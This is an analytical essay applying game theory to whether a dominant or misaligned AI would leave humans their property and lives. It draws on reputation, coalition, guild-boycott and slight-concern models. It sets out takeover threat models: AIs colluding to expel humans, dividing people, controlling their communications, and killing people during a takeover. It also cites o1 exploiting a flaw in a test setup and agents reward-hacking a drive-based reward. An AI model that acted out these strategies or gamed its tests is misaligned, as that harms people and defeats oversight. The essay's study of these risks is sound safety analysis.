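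They reject two simpler proposals. The first is to give AIs legal duties and punish those that break them. This would deter little, because a misaligned AI already expects humans to shut it down. In Thompson's game, the threat of −30 doesn't deter the ASI if it expects −30 anyway. The second is to give AIs a right not to be shut down arbitrarily. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect this right as AIs improved, and one side would gain from it only what the other lost, whereas trade can leave both sides better off.

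Their remedy works only if both sides expect peace. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack gets 1 point by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful, so mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law could help both sides expect peace by giving them obvious rules to coordinate on. In his paper on war, Goldstein is less optimistic about such coordination, because states can agree to spare each other's cities and civilians, but an AI may not have any.

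A more serious objection is that the gains from trade may not last. If an AI could do nearly everything itself, future trade might be worth only 1 point to it instead of 10. It would then get 4 points from peace and 5 from attacking. Humans who foresaw this might attack first, so the commitment problem would return. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for a long time, but in the hamburger example the value of human work was not enough to make seizure unprofitable. They accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking.

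AI rights could also bring that situation closer, since an AI that owned property could buy computing power and hire people to protect it. Some experts fear that AI rights would outlaw the off-switch humans might need in an emergency. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that the law could balance AI rights against human safety and allow a shutdown after due process. It adds that AIs might cooperate less if humans could delete them at will. Due process seems workable for a slow contract dispute, but a hearing could take far too long if an AI were about to escape.

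### A reputation for toughness

Reputation might help when victims are too weak to punish. But the best-known result about reputation is worrying, because it shows how a patient player can use its reputation to get more from others. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that such a player can secure nearly its Stackelberg value against a series of opponents who each play once and know what happened before. The opponents only have to think there is some chance, however small, that the player is committed to one course of action.

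Suppose a dominant agent visits one village after another, each with 100 units, and demands 60. If a village refuses, the agent can spend 10 units to destroy most of the village's property, leaving it with 20. If there were only one visit, the agent would not carry out this threat, because it would gain nothing by doing so. A village that gives in keeps 40, so it will refuse only if it thinks the chance of punishment is below 75%.

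Now suppose the villages think there is a 1% chance that the agent always punishes refusal, perhaps because someone built it that way. If a village refuses and the agent punishes it, the other villages see a punishment they thought less than 75% likely. An agent that always punishes would certainly have done this, so the probability that the agent is of that kind rises by at least a third. After at most 16 punished refusals, that probability is above 75% and every later village pays. The agent loses up to 160 units by punishing those 16 villages, but then collects 60 from each of the rest. Ignoring discounting, it comes out ahead by the 19th village.

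If the villages initially thought there was a 10% chance, at most eight would refuse. That starting estimate may be more realistic for an AI, since people can easily believe that a machine will follow a rule even when doing so hurts it. Larger demands slow the process down, so up to 366 villages might refuse a demand of 79 units, which leaves a village only one unit better off than punishment would.

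Weaker parties can build such a reputation too. Fearon cites the Finns and the Chechens, who fought losing wars against much larger opponents to show that they would be hard to subjugate. In Thompson's game with expensive sanctions, humans lose 20 units more by punishing a theft than by ignoring it. If one punishment persuaded the ASI to buy its zinc from then on, punishing would be worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.25. But this can work only if the weaker party survives the first fight and its resistance hurts the stronger one.

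A reputation for restraint can also be valuable to a dominant agent, because people produce more when they don't expect to be robbed. But the agent needs only enough restraint to keep them producing. If villagers could hide and live on 20 units, reliably taking 79 and leaving them 21 would be enough. Restraint is also harder to demonstrate than toughness, because if the villagers hide from the start, the agent has no chance to show that it would have left them anything.

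### Would AIs respect human property?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Matthew Barnett have argued that AIs would leave human property alone because they would need their own property to be secure. Hanson compares humans to retired people today. Workers could vote or band together to seize retirees' savings, but that would weaken laws they also rely on. Barnett makes a similar point about billionaires, whose wealth is safer because other owners worry about what a government would take next if it confiscated that wealth. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes that AIs should own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist, also expects AIs to value legal protection from each other and from humans.

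The argument requires many AIs with different goals, none of them able to dominate the rest. It doesn't require that the AIs care about humans or that humans can enforce the law. AIs could enforce it against each other, using institutions that grew out of today's courts and contracts. A purely selfish AI would then obey the law, as purely selfish people often do, because lawbreakers lose trading partners and risk punishment.

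Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this kind of reasoning in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think people often keep promises even when it doesn't benefit them because evolution gave them a general dislike of cheating, and that training is unlikely to give an AI the same trait. In their view, an AI would keep a promise only if it gained by doing so. They add that an AI could keep its word to partners who can tell whether it will and cheat those who can't.

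They compare this with buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth $10,000 to you, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. You should buy only if there is at least an 80% chance that the car works. A dealer might sell good cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. Other buyers could then learn very little from the dealer's reputation among mechanics. Humans would be like those other buyers, because they can't inspect an AI and work out what it will do after it becomes superintelligent.

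Superintelligent AIs might be able to inspect each other. Yudkowsky and Soares describe work by their institute on programs that read each other's code before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it, and two FairBots cooperate. Another, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, except for some that would cooperate whatever it did, which it exploits. AIs that could inspect each other this way might trust each other without caring how any of them treated humans.

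This weakens Hanson and Barnett's premise that AIs need to respect everyone's property to protect their own. The evidence is limited, though, because those programs were short and built for the purpose. Large AI systems might find each other nearly as hard to read as humans find them. If so, they would still need courts, contracts and a record of past behaviour.

A historical objection to the premise that robbing humans would alarm other owners is that one group's property can be secure while that group takes another's. European governments broke treaties with Native Americans, and Yudkowsky and Soares note that concern for their reputation evidently did not stop them. Carlos, Feir and Redish found that settlers' own property rights grew stronger over the same period, and the rule in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* restricted only purchases from Native Americans.

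Barnett's best reply is that AIs may lack such a clear dividing line. He expects AIs of many abilities, some no more capable than people, so a rule against "unproductive owners" would also threaten older and weaker AIs. Those AIs would have a selfish reason to defend human property, since they might lose their own next. This is plausible if AIs divide by ability or wealth. But a rule that applied only to biological humans would be simple to state and would threaten no AI. Whether AIs could agree on such a rule and stick to it depends on how united they are.

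Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a record of kept promises loses its value once one side becomes strong enough to break them safely. They say that the Europeans saw themselves as being in the last round of the game. The same could apply to an AI that kept its agreements while humans could still shut it down. They concede that weaker AIs may keep promises, and that some Europeans mostly kept theirs. They are confident that a superintelligence would have no lasting commitment to honesty, but this depends on a prediction about training, which is harder to support than their point about incentives.

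Hanson and Barnett's argument is a much stronger reason to expect order among AIs than to expect that order to include humans. It is strongest while many AIs still depend on institutions that protect both AIs and humans. It would fail if one AI became dominant, and could also fail without one if AIs found a reliable way to exclude humans from that protection.

### What observers must see and care about

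Suppose an AI trades with ten others and earns 20 units a year from each. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, this trade is worth 2,000 units in total. The AI would expect to gain from seizing human property worth 100 units unless there was more than a 5% chance that all ten would stop trading with it. For property worth 1,500 units, the chance would have to exceed 75%. A small risk of losing its trading partners could therefore deter an AI from small thefts but not from seizing most of what humans own.

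Other AIs can punish a seizure only if they notice it and recognise that it broke an agreement. This is easier with land in a public register or a contract that others can read than with a private promise. Others might see no clear breach if an AI moved prices slightly against its human customers or persuaded them to sign away their rights. Humans could also be unable to report what had happened if the AI controlled their communications.

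The observers must then see the seizure as evidence of how the AI would treat them. They might not see it that way if they could inspect its code or punish it themselves. They might welcome evidence that it was tough, for instance if they wanted it as an ally. If they were also taking from humans, they would have little reason to object.

Humans could make it harder for AIs to treat them as a separate class by holding property in forms that AIs also use. If humans and AIs owned shares in the same companies, recorded in the same ledger, seizing the human shares would mean tampering with records that AI owners relied on. Humans could also trade through AI agents that didn't reveal whether they were acting for a person or another AI, so a cheat couldn't be sure which it was cheating. These measures would have to withstand AIs' attempts to identify the human owners, and would protect people only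 while the AIs that might cheat them still needed to trade with others.

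## Whether the strong hold together and the weak can combine

If several AIs agreed to seize what humans own, the strongest could then use its gains to turn on the others. An AI that foresaw this might refuse to take part, even if it cared nothing for humans.

### Who would be next

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this fear in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Each member of a ruling group has a known amount of power. Members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest, who lose everything. The survivors can then do the same among themselves. When the expulsions stop, those who remain divide the spoils in proportion to their power.

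Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them can expel the third. If the AIs with 3 and 4 expelled the one with 5, they could get 43 and 57 of 100 units instead of 25 and 33. But the AI with 4 would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could expel the one with 3. The weaker member of any pair faces the same danger, so it refuses to help expel the third AI, and all three stay.

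If an AI with a power of 10 joins them, the original three have 12 between them, so they can expel it, and they know they will be safe with each other afterwards. None of them would side with the newcomer, because it is stronger than any two of them combined and could later expel them both. The strongest AI therefore loses everything. It would be safe only with a power of at least 12, and with more than 12 it could expel all the others.

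A coalition whose members have powers 3, 4 and 5 is self-enforcing, because no subgroup able to seize power would survive the next round of infighting. Acemoglu and his colleagues prove that for almost any set of powers, exactly one self-enforcing coalition ends up in control.

Soviet politics after Stalin's death in 1953 looked a little like the example with four AIs. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the security police, was probably the most dangerous of Stalin's successors. The others arrested him within four months and had him shot by the end of the year. But they did not settle into a stable group, and by 1957 Nikita Khrushchev had pushed out several of the men who had helped him remove Beria. Real politicians have to guess how strong their partners are, which makes it harder to know who will be safe.

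This kind of fear protects members of the coalition, but humans would need some power to be among them. Suppose humans join the AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5. If humans have a power of 0.5, the three AIs expel them, since the AIs' coalition is stable without them. If humans have a power of 2, they can form a self-enforcing coalition with the AIs that have 3 and 4. Those two expel the AI with 5 and keep humans, who claim a smaller share. Humans need a power of more than 1 for this, enough to stop the AI with 4 from dominating the new coalition. The strongest AI would therefore have a reason to keep humans below that level.

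*Guarding the Guardians* extends the idea from the rulers' own safety to the rights of their subjects. In its model, rulers can credibly promise to protect individual rights only if they share power more widely than they would later like. Sharing power works because it gives more people a reason to defend the existing order, including against other members of the ruling group. Rulers in the model share more power when new technology raises the return on investment. That is encouraging for humans if they are the ones who invest, but AIs might need only each other's investment.

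### The danger of being second

An AI that is strong but not the strongest may also have little to gain from robbing humans. In the model in *The curse of wealth and power* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2004), each agent can, at a small cost, seize the wealth of one weaker agent, including anything the weaker agent has just seized. All agents choose at the same time.

Suppose an AI has 50 units of wealth, a weaker AI has 30 and a still weaker human group has 20. The strongest AI seizes the second AI's wealth. The second AI then has no reason to rob the humans, because it would spend resources on the theft and lose the proceeds to the strongest AI. The strongest AI ends up with 80 units before costs, the second AI with nothing and the humans with their original 20.

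If the strongest AI could take only what its victim owned at the start, the second AI would rob the humans and keep the 20 units. So the humans are safe only because the second AI can't hold on to what it steals. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that when stronger agents start out richer and seizing wealth uses few resources, the second strongest always does worse on average than some weaker agent. The result may not hold if everyone starts with the same wealth.

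The main weakness of this protection is that it assumes the strongest agent can rob only one other directly. That may be realistic for a person or a small army, but an AI that could run many copies of itself could rob everyone at once. The model also rules out alliances, though a second AI that expected to lose everything would have a strong reason to seek one, perhaps even with the humans.

### Whether AIs could bind themselves

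The group of 3, 4 and 5 holds together because its members cannot make a binding promise to stop after one expulsion. If they could, any majority could expel the others and agree to go no further. The majority with the least total power would form, because its members would get the largest shares.

| Powers | In control without binding promises | In control with binding promises |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
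| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3, 4 and 5 |
| Humans with 0.5; AIs with 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 and 5 | 3 and 4 |
| Humans with 2; AIs with 3, 4, 5 | Humans, 3 and 4 | 3 and 5 |

Binding promises can help or hurt the weak. In the first row, the weakest AI gains because it will join an alliance for the smallest share. But humans with a power of 2 lose their place, because the AIs no longer need a third party to keep them from turning on each other.

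AIs might be able to make such promises in ways that human politicians can't. They might read each other's code, as FairBot and PrudentBot do. Two AIs could also build a new one that pursued a compromise between their goals, then hand over their weapons to it. Copies of one AI might already share a goal, in which case none would gain by expelling another.

Each of these methods has problems. Large AIs may be too hard to read, and an AI could display one version of itself while running another. Whoever builds the compromise AI could give it a hidden loyalty. Copies might each want resources for themselves, just as two people with identical tastes can want the same house. They could also become less alike as they learned different things.

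These problems would probably protect humans for a while, but it seems unwise to rely on them for long. AIs would have a lot to gain by solving them, and they could form a pact without revealing everything about themselves. It may be enough for each to monitor the other's weapons and computers. Humans would be the least able to join, because they couldn't check the AIs' promises or show their own intentions in code.

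### Helpers an AI could not control

An AI that can't bind others may also have a reason not to create stronger ones. Gans argues that a paperclip-making AI would not switch on a helper whose job was to gain power, because it would then face the same control problem that humans face with AI. He defines a control problem as a case where the new AI has different interests, is stronger than whoever switched it on, and wants more than everyone up to that level of strength has.

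Gans's argument assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specific goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specializes in it. Such a specialist would spend everything it could seize on becoming more powerful, including the paperclip maker's resources. The paperclip maker would therefore not create one, because it would rather make a few paperclips without help than none at all. It would still employ research AIs, because it could withhold resources from them. Those AIs would avoid creating a power specialist, because it would seize their resources too. He concludes that these AIs would remain unable to seize anything and would have to trade for what they wanted.

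Dictators often make a similar choice when they appoint loyalists to jobs that require competence. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes this pattern in its review of research on how dictators try to survive coups and uprisings. A less capable minister does worse work but is presumably less of a threat.

Gans argues that giving the helper the goal of supplying the paperclip maker may not solve the problem, because the helper could never be certain it had finished. It might therefore stay on and keep gathering power in case it needed more, using resources that could have become paperclips. This is plausible if the goal is badly specified, but an AI better than humans at designing other AIs might avoid that mistake.

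The assumption that an AI can't improve itself directly is more doubtful. An AI might become more powerful through further training or by running more copies of itself, without creating anything with a different goal. Gans acknowledges that the paperclip catastrophe becomes possible again if an AI can keep its original goals while it improves, but he leaves open whether it can.

His proof also treats the loss of control as certain. Suppose the AI can make 10 units of paperclips alone, 100 with a loyal helper and none with a disloyal one. If it maximises expected paperclips, it will switch on the helper whenever the chance of loyalty is above 10%. An AI that expected humans to shut it down soon would accept even worse odds. Humans are already taking a similar gamble by building AIs they aren't sure they can control, partly because they fear competitors will do so first. Humans might also build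 a power-seeking AI, for instance for an army, in which case no paperclip maker would have to switch it on.

### Merchants who boycotted together

Besides relying on divisions among the strong, the weak can combine against a ruler who remains stronger than all of them. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) argue in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* that medieval merchant guilds did this. A town's ruler could easily rob foreign merchants or leave them unprotected. Guilds let merchants boycott the town together, which made a ruler's promise of protection believable and allowed trade to grow.

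Greif's later restatement of the argument, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, explains why individual boycotts were not enough. Suppose x merchants bring a town trade worth 2,000x − x² units a season. Trade peaks at a million units, with 1,000 merchants. The ruler taxes it at 20% and spends half the tax on protection. With a discount factor of 0.6, the ruler values all future seasons together at 1.5 times the current one.

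Leaving one of the 1,000 merchants unprotected saves the ruler 100 units. If that merchant alone stays away afterwards, trade falls by just 1 unit a season, because in a full market one more merchant adds almost no trade.

| Who stays away for good | Ruler's saving now | Ruler's later loss |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | 100 | 0.15 |
| The victim and 24 friends | 100 | 94 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 100 | 150,000 |

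Even if a guild discovered only one such offence in a thousand, the threat of a complete boycott would be worth an expected 150 units to the ruler, more than the saving. In general, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* shows that a complete boycott can protect merchants at the most productive level of trade if

c ≤ (τ − c) × δ/(1 − δ)

where τ is the tax and c is the cost of protection, both per unit of trade, and δ is the discount factor. In the example, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.15.

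But merchants may be tempted to break the boycott. When few are trading, each one is valuable, so the ruler can credibly promise to treat a returning merchant well. In the example, such promises are credible for up to 500 merchants, who would bring back three quarters of the trade. The expected loss from an offence would then fall from 150 units to about 38, and the ruler would go back to cheating. A guild therefore needs a way to punish members who break the boycott. Many guilds could do this by taking away valuable trading rights that they controlled at home.

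Bruges treated foreign merchants better when they could sustain a boycott. In 1280, German merchants and most other foreigners moved their trade from Bruges to Aardenburg in protest at abuses. Bruges won them back two years later with a new agreement. It then broke the agreement with the Germans but respected the rights of better organised groups, such as the Italians. The German association could discipline only the merchants who were in Bruges, so others could have taken their place in a boycott.

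German towns soon gained more control over each other. When Bremen refused to join a 1284 embargo of Norway, the other towns shut its merchants out of all their associations abroad. The Germans boycotted Bruges by themselves from 1307 to 1309, and this time the town kept the resulting agreement. Bruges tried to break another boycott in 1358 by offering privileges to merchants from Cologne, but Cologne refused, and Bruges gave in two years later.

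Merchant guilds may have had another way to keep members loyal besides punishing them. *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds*, by von der Fehr and Harbord, presents a model in which individual merchants have no incentive to break a boycott if their guild demands that the ruler compensate victims.

The economic historian Ogilvie takes a much less favourable view of guilds in general. In *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), she argues that they were a way for their members and political elites to enrich themselves together. Greif defends merchant guilds by arguing that powerful rulers would hardly have helped foreigners set up a cartel against the rulers themselves unless it also increased trade. But a ruler might have accepted a cartel in return for part of its profits. A guild could have protected its members from the ruler while helping the members and the ruler exploit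 everyone else.

A well-organised company or country might likewise win good terms for itself from a dominant AI at the expense of other people. Even a perfectly united boycott or refusal to produce would fail if the AI could replace or seize what people supplied.

### Dividing the weak

A ruler can try to prevent united resistance by treating some subjects better than others. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, describes the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens whose interests differ. Officials respect limits on their power only if they would lose more than they gained by breaking them, which depends on whether citizens would resist together.

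Suppose a ruler takes 20 units from group A and gives 5 of them to group B. Each group that resists loses 5 units, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If it succeeded, A would get its 20 units back, for a net gain of 15. B would lose 10 units, 5 from resisting and the 5 the ruler gave it. B therefore doesn't resist, A gives in and the ruler keeps 15 units.

B might still help if it expected to be robbed in turn. If each group were the victim half the time, B would lose an average of 7.5 units a year. If resisting together once would stop all future theft, then with a discount factor of 0.9, B would avoid future losses worth 67.5 units by giving up 10 now. But if B is confident that it will always be the favourite, it would also expect to lose 5 units in every later year by helping A. The ruler therefore has to convince only one of the two groups that it will not be robbed.

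Even when both groups would gain by resisting, each needs to know that the other will resist the same act. Weingast applies this to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. James II had relied on the Tories against their Whig rivals, but both parties turned on him once he threatened the Tories as well. The Declaration of Rights in 1689 then listed things a king must not do, which gave both parties the same test for when to resist.

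Cason and Mui (2006), in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game*, tested a game of this kind with a leader and two other players. When the two players could not communicate, leaders left both of them alone only 7% of the time. This rose to between 25% and 37% when the players could exchange non-binding messages about whether they would resist. Leaders who could read the messages used them to choose a victim. In repeated versions of the game, repetition alone was far from enough to stop leaders from dividing the other players, and whether the favoured player signalled that it would resist mattered a great deal.

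A dominant AI could divide people much more finely than a king could. It might offer each person separate terms, work out who was likely to resist and pay just enough of them not to. It might also control the channels people would use to organise. People's best defence would be to agree on a few simple limits, such as a ban on seizing registered property, and to treat a breach against anyone as a reason for everyone to act. They would have to do this while acting together could still hurt the AI.

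### One dominant AI or several

Several rival AIs would give humans more possible allies. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that this would be safer than a single superintelligence. In their example, each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single AI that took control would therefore have a 10% chance of siding with humans, while about a tenth of a large group of AIs would do so. Those AIs could speak up for humans, who might also gain influence by joining a larger coalition, as small countries sometimes do.

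This reasoning depends on how independent the AIs' values are. If ten AIs each had a separate 10% chance of sharing human values, there would be a 65% chance that at least one did. But if developers trained them all in much the same way, they might all turn out well or all turn out badly. The chance could then be as low as 10%, and having ten AIs would add little safety.

Rival AIs could also fight a long war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that humans could become civilian casualties, and that gambling on one AI might be safer if such wars were likely enough. If humans would not survive a lasting war, several AIs would be safer than one only if the chance of avoiding such a war, multiplied by the chance that friendly AIs could protect humans in peacetime, were above 10%. With a 50% chance of avoiding war, friendly AIs would need a better than 20% chance of protecting humans in peacetime.

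Peaceful competition might be dangerous too. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes automated companies that trade mainly with each other and gradually use up resources that humans need to live. As in *Gradual Disempowerment*, no AI has to seize power for this to happen. A single AI that cared even slightly about humans could stop such a process, but several AIs might fail to agree on how.

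Humans may not get to choose between one AI and several. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a race in which the first powerful AI attacks its potential rivals as soon as it can. It ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the second AI is ready after 18 days and survives. With a lag of 60 days and an attack that takes only 6, it has no chance. How long an AI takes to become powerful makes no difference in the model, as long as it takes both AIs equally long.

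The two philosophers provisionally think that attacks will often be quicker to prepare than defences, and that the lag will often be longer than the time needed for an attack. In a cyberattack, for example, an attacker needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed. With much more investment, the defender may find nearly all the weaknesses, and the advantage can shift to the defender. More developers close to the frontier would shorten the lag. But their simple model assumes that the leader will attack, and a leader that feared a joint response from its rivals might not.

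If several AIs did survive, the balance of power among them would matter more than their number. Suppose AIs friendly to humans hold 10% of all power and two hostile blocs hold 46% and 44%. No bloc has a majority, so all three stay, by the same reasoning as with 3, 4 and 5. If one hostile bloc held 60%, it could expel both of the others. If AIs learned to make binding promises, the friendly AIs might also do better than humans could, because they could join a pact that humans had no way to verify. In the case with the 46% and 44% blocs, the 44% bloc would prefer to partner with the friendly AIs, because together they would have a majority and the friendly AIs would claim the smallest share.

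## Limits that come from the strong agent's own aims

An AI that no rival could restrain might still leave people something if its own aims gave it a reason to. It might already have all it wanted, or it might care a little about the people it had overpowered. It might also worry that something stronger would one day treat it as it had treated them. These reasons would protect even people who produce nothing the AI can use and have no way to fight back.

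### Aims that part of the resources can satisfy

Suppose the dominant agent in the running example needs 30 of the 100 units to make a million paperclips and has no other aim. In the jungle model, it takes 30 units and leaves the rest. Gans notes Bostrom's reply that the agent could never be quite sure it had made a million. It could always use more resources to count again or build better computers for counting, and it would have nothing else to do with them.

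How far this goes depends on how quickly extra precautions lose their value. If they lose it quickly, a very small reason to stop can be enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has miscounted, and each further unit it spends on checking halves that chance. If nothing else matters to it, it will use all 70 remaining units, although the chance of an error falls below one in a trillion after 34. If each unit it takes also adds a one in a million chance of ruining the project, perhaps by provoking people to fight back, it will stop after 13 units and leave the other 57.

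Defence may lose its value more slowly. If the agent faces a 1% danger from unknown rivals, and x units of defence reduce that danger to 1%/(1 + x), it will take all 70 units even though taking each one still carries a one in a million risk. Bostrom's reply is therefore more convincing for an agent that fears attack than for one that fears it has miscounted.

A dominant AI might see people as a threat. Soares points out in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them all. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that even a moderately advanced civilization could keep the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He seems right about an AI that is already secure. An AI in the middle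 of a takeover has far fewer resources to spare, and Christiano agrees that it might kill a lot of people to win.

Yudkowsky doubts that AIs with modest aims would solve the problem, even if they were possible. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. Its developer would call it a failure and build another AI. He also thinks that training AIs to solve hard problems makes them tenacious. His example is OpenAI's 2024 model o1, which found that the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It used a flaw in the test setup to start the program and get the answer.

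But an agent can pursue a goal tenaciously without wanting unlimited resources. The chess program Stockfish, another of his examples, contests every pawn but has no use for the pieces on the next board. His more technical points are stronger. An AI content with a modest result might still build a successor that wanted much more, since that would also achieve the modest result. And if training gave an AI a hundred different wants, a single unlimited one would be enough to make it use everything it could reach.

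Limiting what an AI can gain also doesn't ensure that it wants what its designers intended. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a reward modelled on hunger, in which an agent earns points by reducing a drive. If the drive starts at 10 and ends at 2, the agent earns 8 points in total, whatever happens in between, so it can't collect reward forever. In several tasks, the trained agents learned to satisfy the drive by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Such an agent might need very little, but it could still want to protect its shortcut from anyone who might remove it.

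Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, is more hopeful about modest aims. He suggests that it may be technically easier to give a superintelligence a goal that limited resources can largely satisfy than to align it fully with what humans want. Limited resources also seem enough to largely satisfy human values. He thinks people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100 galaxies, although the expected number is the same.

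An agent that values each additional resource less than the last has less reason to gamble on a takeover. Suppose it could have 20% of all resources by agreement, or try to seize everything with a 40% chance of success and end up with nothing if it fails. If twice the resources are worth twice as much to it, it does better to try. If value rises only with the square root of resources, and having everything is worth 1, the agreement is worth about 0.45 and the attempt 0.40, so it accepts the agreement. But this protects people only while a takeover is risky. An agent that could seize everything without risk would do so unless more resources had no value to it or it had some reason to leave them to others.

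### How much a slight concern would leave

One such reason would be a slight concern for the people who would otherwise lose everything. Suppose an agent controls all resources, keeps a share 1 − y and leaves people a share y. It values its own share in proportion to its size and values theirs at ε·ln(y), where ε measures how much it cares. It therefore maximizes

(1 − y) + ε·ln(y)

Let y be the share of everything that the agent leaves to people, and let ε be the weight it puts on its concern for them. As the agent increases y, it loses value at a rate of 1 per unit of share and gains value at a rate of ε/y. These rates are equal when y = ε, so an agent whose concern has a weight of one millionth leaves people one millionth of everything.

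In the running example, the weaker party needs 20 units to survive, and slight concern from the agent would leave it 0.0001. Such concern helps people only when the agent has vastly more than they need. The table shows how much it would leave them if the agent were dividing the Sun's whole output.

| Concern (ε) | Energy left, compared with the sunlight that reaches Earth | Energy left, compared with what 8 billion human bodies use |
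|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 2,200 times as much | 480 million times as much |
| One billionth | 2.2 times as much | 480,000 times as much |
| One trillionth | About 1/450 | 480 times as much |

Even a strong agent that gave only one trillionth of its concern to humans could keep them alive, though not on an Earth with its present sunlight. They might have to live in shelters or as simulations of their brains.

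The result depends heavily on the logarithm, which makes leaving people nothing infinitely bad. If the agent instead valued people's share at ε·y, it would leave them nothing whenever ε was below 1, because it would always value a unit more by keeping it. A less extreme choice is ε·ln(1 + y/k), where k is a fixed share such as one billionth. The agent then leaves people ε − k if ε is greater than k, and nothing otherwise. With k at one billionth, an agent whose ε was one millionth would leave almost the same share as before, but an agent whose ε was one trillionth would leave people nothing, and they would die.

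How much an AI would lose by sparing people also depends on how patient it is. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion into space by less than a month. A patient AI, which cares little about when it gets resources, would lose well under a billionth of what it could eventually reach. For an AI with an annual discount factor of 0.9, a month's delay reduces the value of everything that comes after it by about 0.9%, nearly nine million times a billionth. So patience helps people if the AI cares about them slightly, although it makes an AI more dangerous to them where it could get more from their land and energy without them.

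Competition between AIs could add just as much to what an AI would give up by sparing people. A month's delay hardly matters to an AI with no rivals, but an AI that expands a few days sooner than a rival might end up with a much larger share of resources. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. People might have more possible allies among several AIs than with only one, but each AI could also lose more by being kind to them.

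### Whether an AI would care, and about what

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault's $77 addresses only the claim that AIs would spare Earth because the Solar System is so large. A low price alone is no reason to buy something. If Arnault spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, far fewer than the number of things he could buy. In the model, when ε is zero, people get nothing, however few resources it would take to keep them.

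Christiano doesn't dispute this. He thinks ε is quite likely to be above zero, and that very little concern would be enough because sparing people would take so few of an AI's resources. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and he argues that people would collectively spend much more than that on all sorts of things, including helping aliens and respecting gods they don't believe in. People also hold back from taking all they can. Among the students who could dismiss their partners, more than half held back. Humans are the only example so far of a highly intelligent species, so Christiano finds it odd to be confident that AIs would care a million times less. AIs learn from human writing, and their developers reward them for seeming kind. Such a slight concern would also use almost none of an AI's resources, so there is little pressure in training to remove it.

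Soares replies that making an AI keep caring even slightly as it becomes more capable and reflects on its goals is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he attributes human kindness partly to people's ability to detect someone who only pretends to care, which often lets those who really care do better. An AI that is already dominant wouldn't need anyone's trust. But Christiano's argument is about the wants an AI acquires in training, when it still has to please people. Those wants might remain after it no longer has to please anyone, just as people are kind to strangers they will never see again.

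Soares's stronger objection is that an AI might care about something close to people instead of people themselves. Suppose it could build artificial beings that gave it ten times as much of what it valued in people for the same resources. If it spends z on these beings, it maximizes

(1 − y − z) + ε·ln(y + 10z)

The best choice is now z = ε and y = 0. The AI gives up the same share as before, but none of it goes to people.

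A dominant AI might also keep people alive but change them. Soares suspects that if humans met a young alien species, they would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than just fulfil its wishes. An AI could try to improve people in ways they would hate, or grant them wishes that ruined them. Christiano answers that someone who cares about others in the ordinary way asks them what they want, and would soon discover that they don't want to die. Soares concedes that the exchange made him think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people around in some altered form.

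Both have a point, but they are answering different questions. Christiano gives good reasons to think an AI's wants would include something about people, but those reasons are weaker evidence that it would leave people alone. Sparing people takes so few resources that a slight preference for changing or replacing them would matter as much as a slight preference for sparing them. People would welcome an AI's concern only if it included some respect for what they choose. That concern might also change with the AI's instructions, since the same model can be told to bargain ruthlessly or kindly.

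Redwood Research puts the chance that a misaligned AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%. This gives roughly a 70% chance that the motive exists and is enough. Because people could also die in the takeover itself or for other reasons, Redwood estimates that about half of all people would die, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader agreed with the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. These numbers are guesses, and they differ mainly because nobody knows how to predict what an AI will want once it no longer needs people's approval.

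### Something stronger than the dominant agent

Even an AI that cared nothing for people might spare them if it thought something stronger could treat it the same way. Suppose sparing people would cost it a share c of what it values. It thinks there is a probability q that a stronger being will treat it as it treats people, and it would lose a share L if that being showed no mercy. It gains by sparing people if

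qL > c

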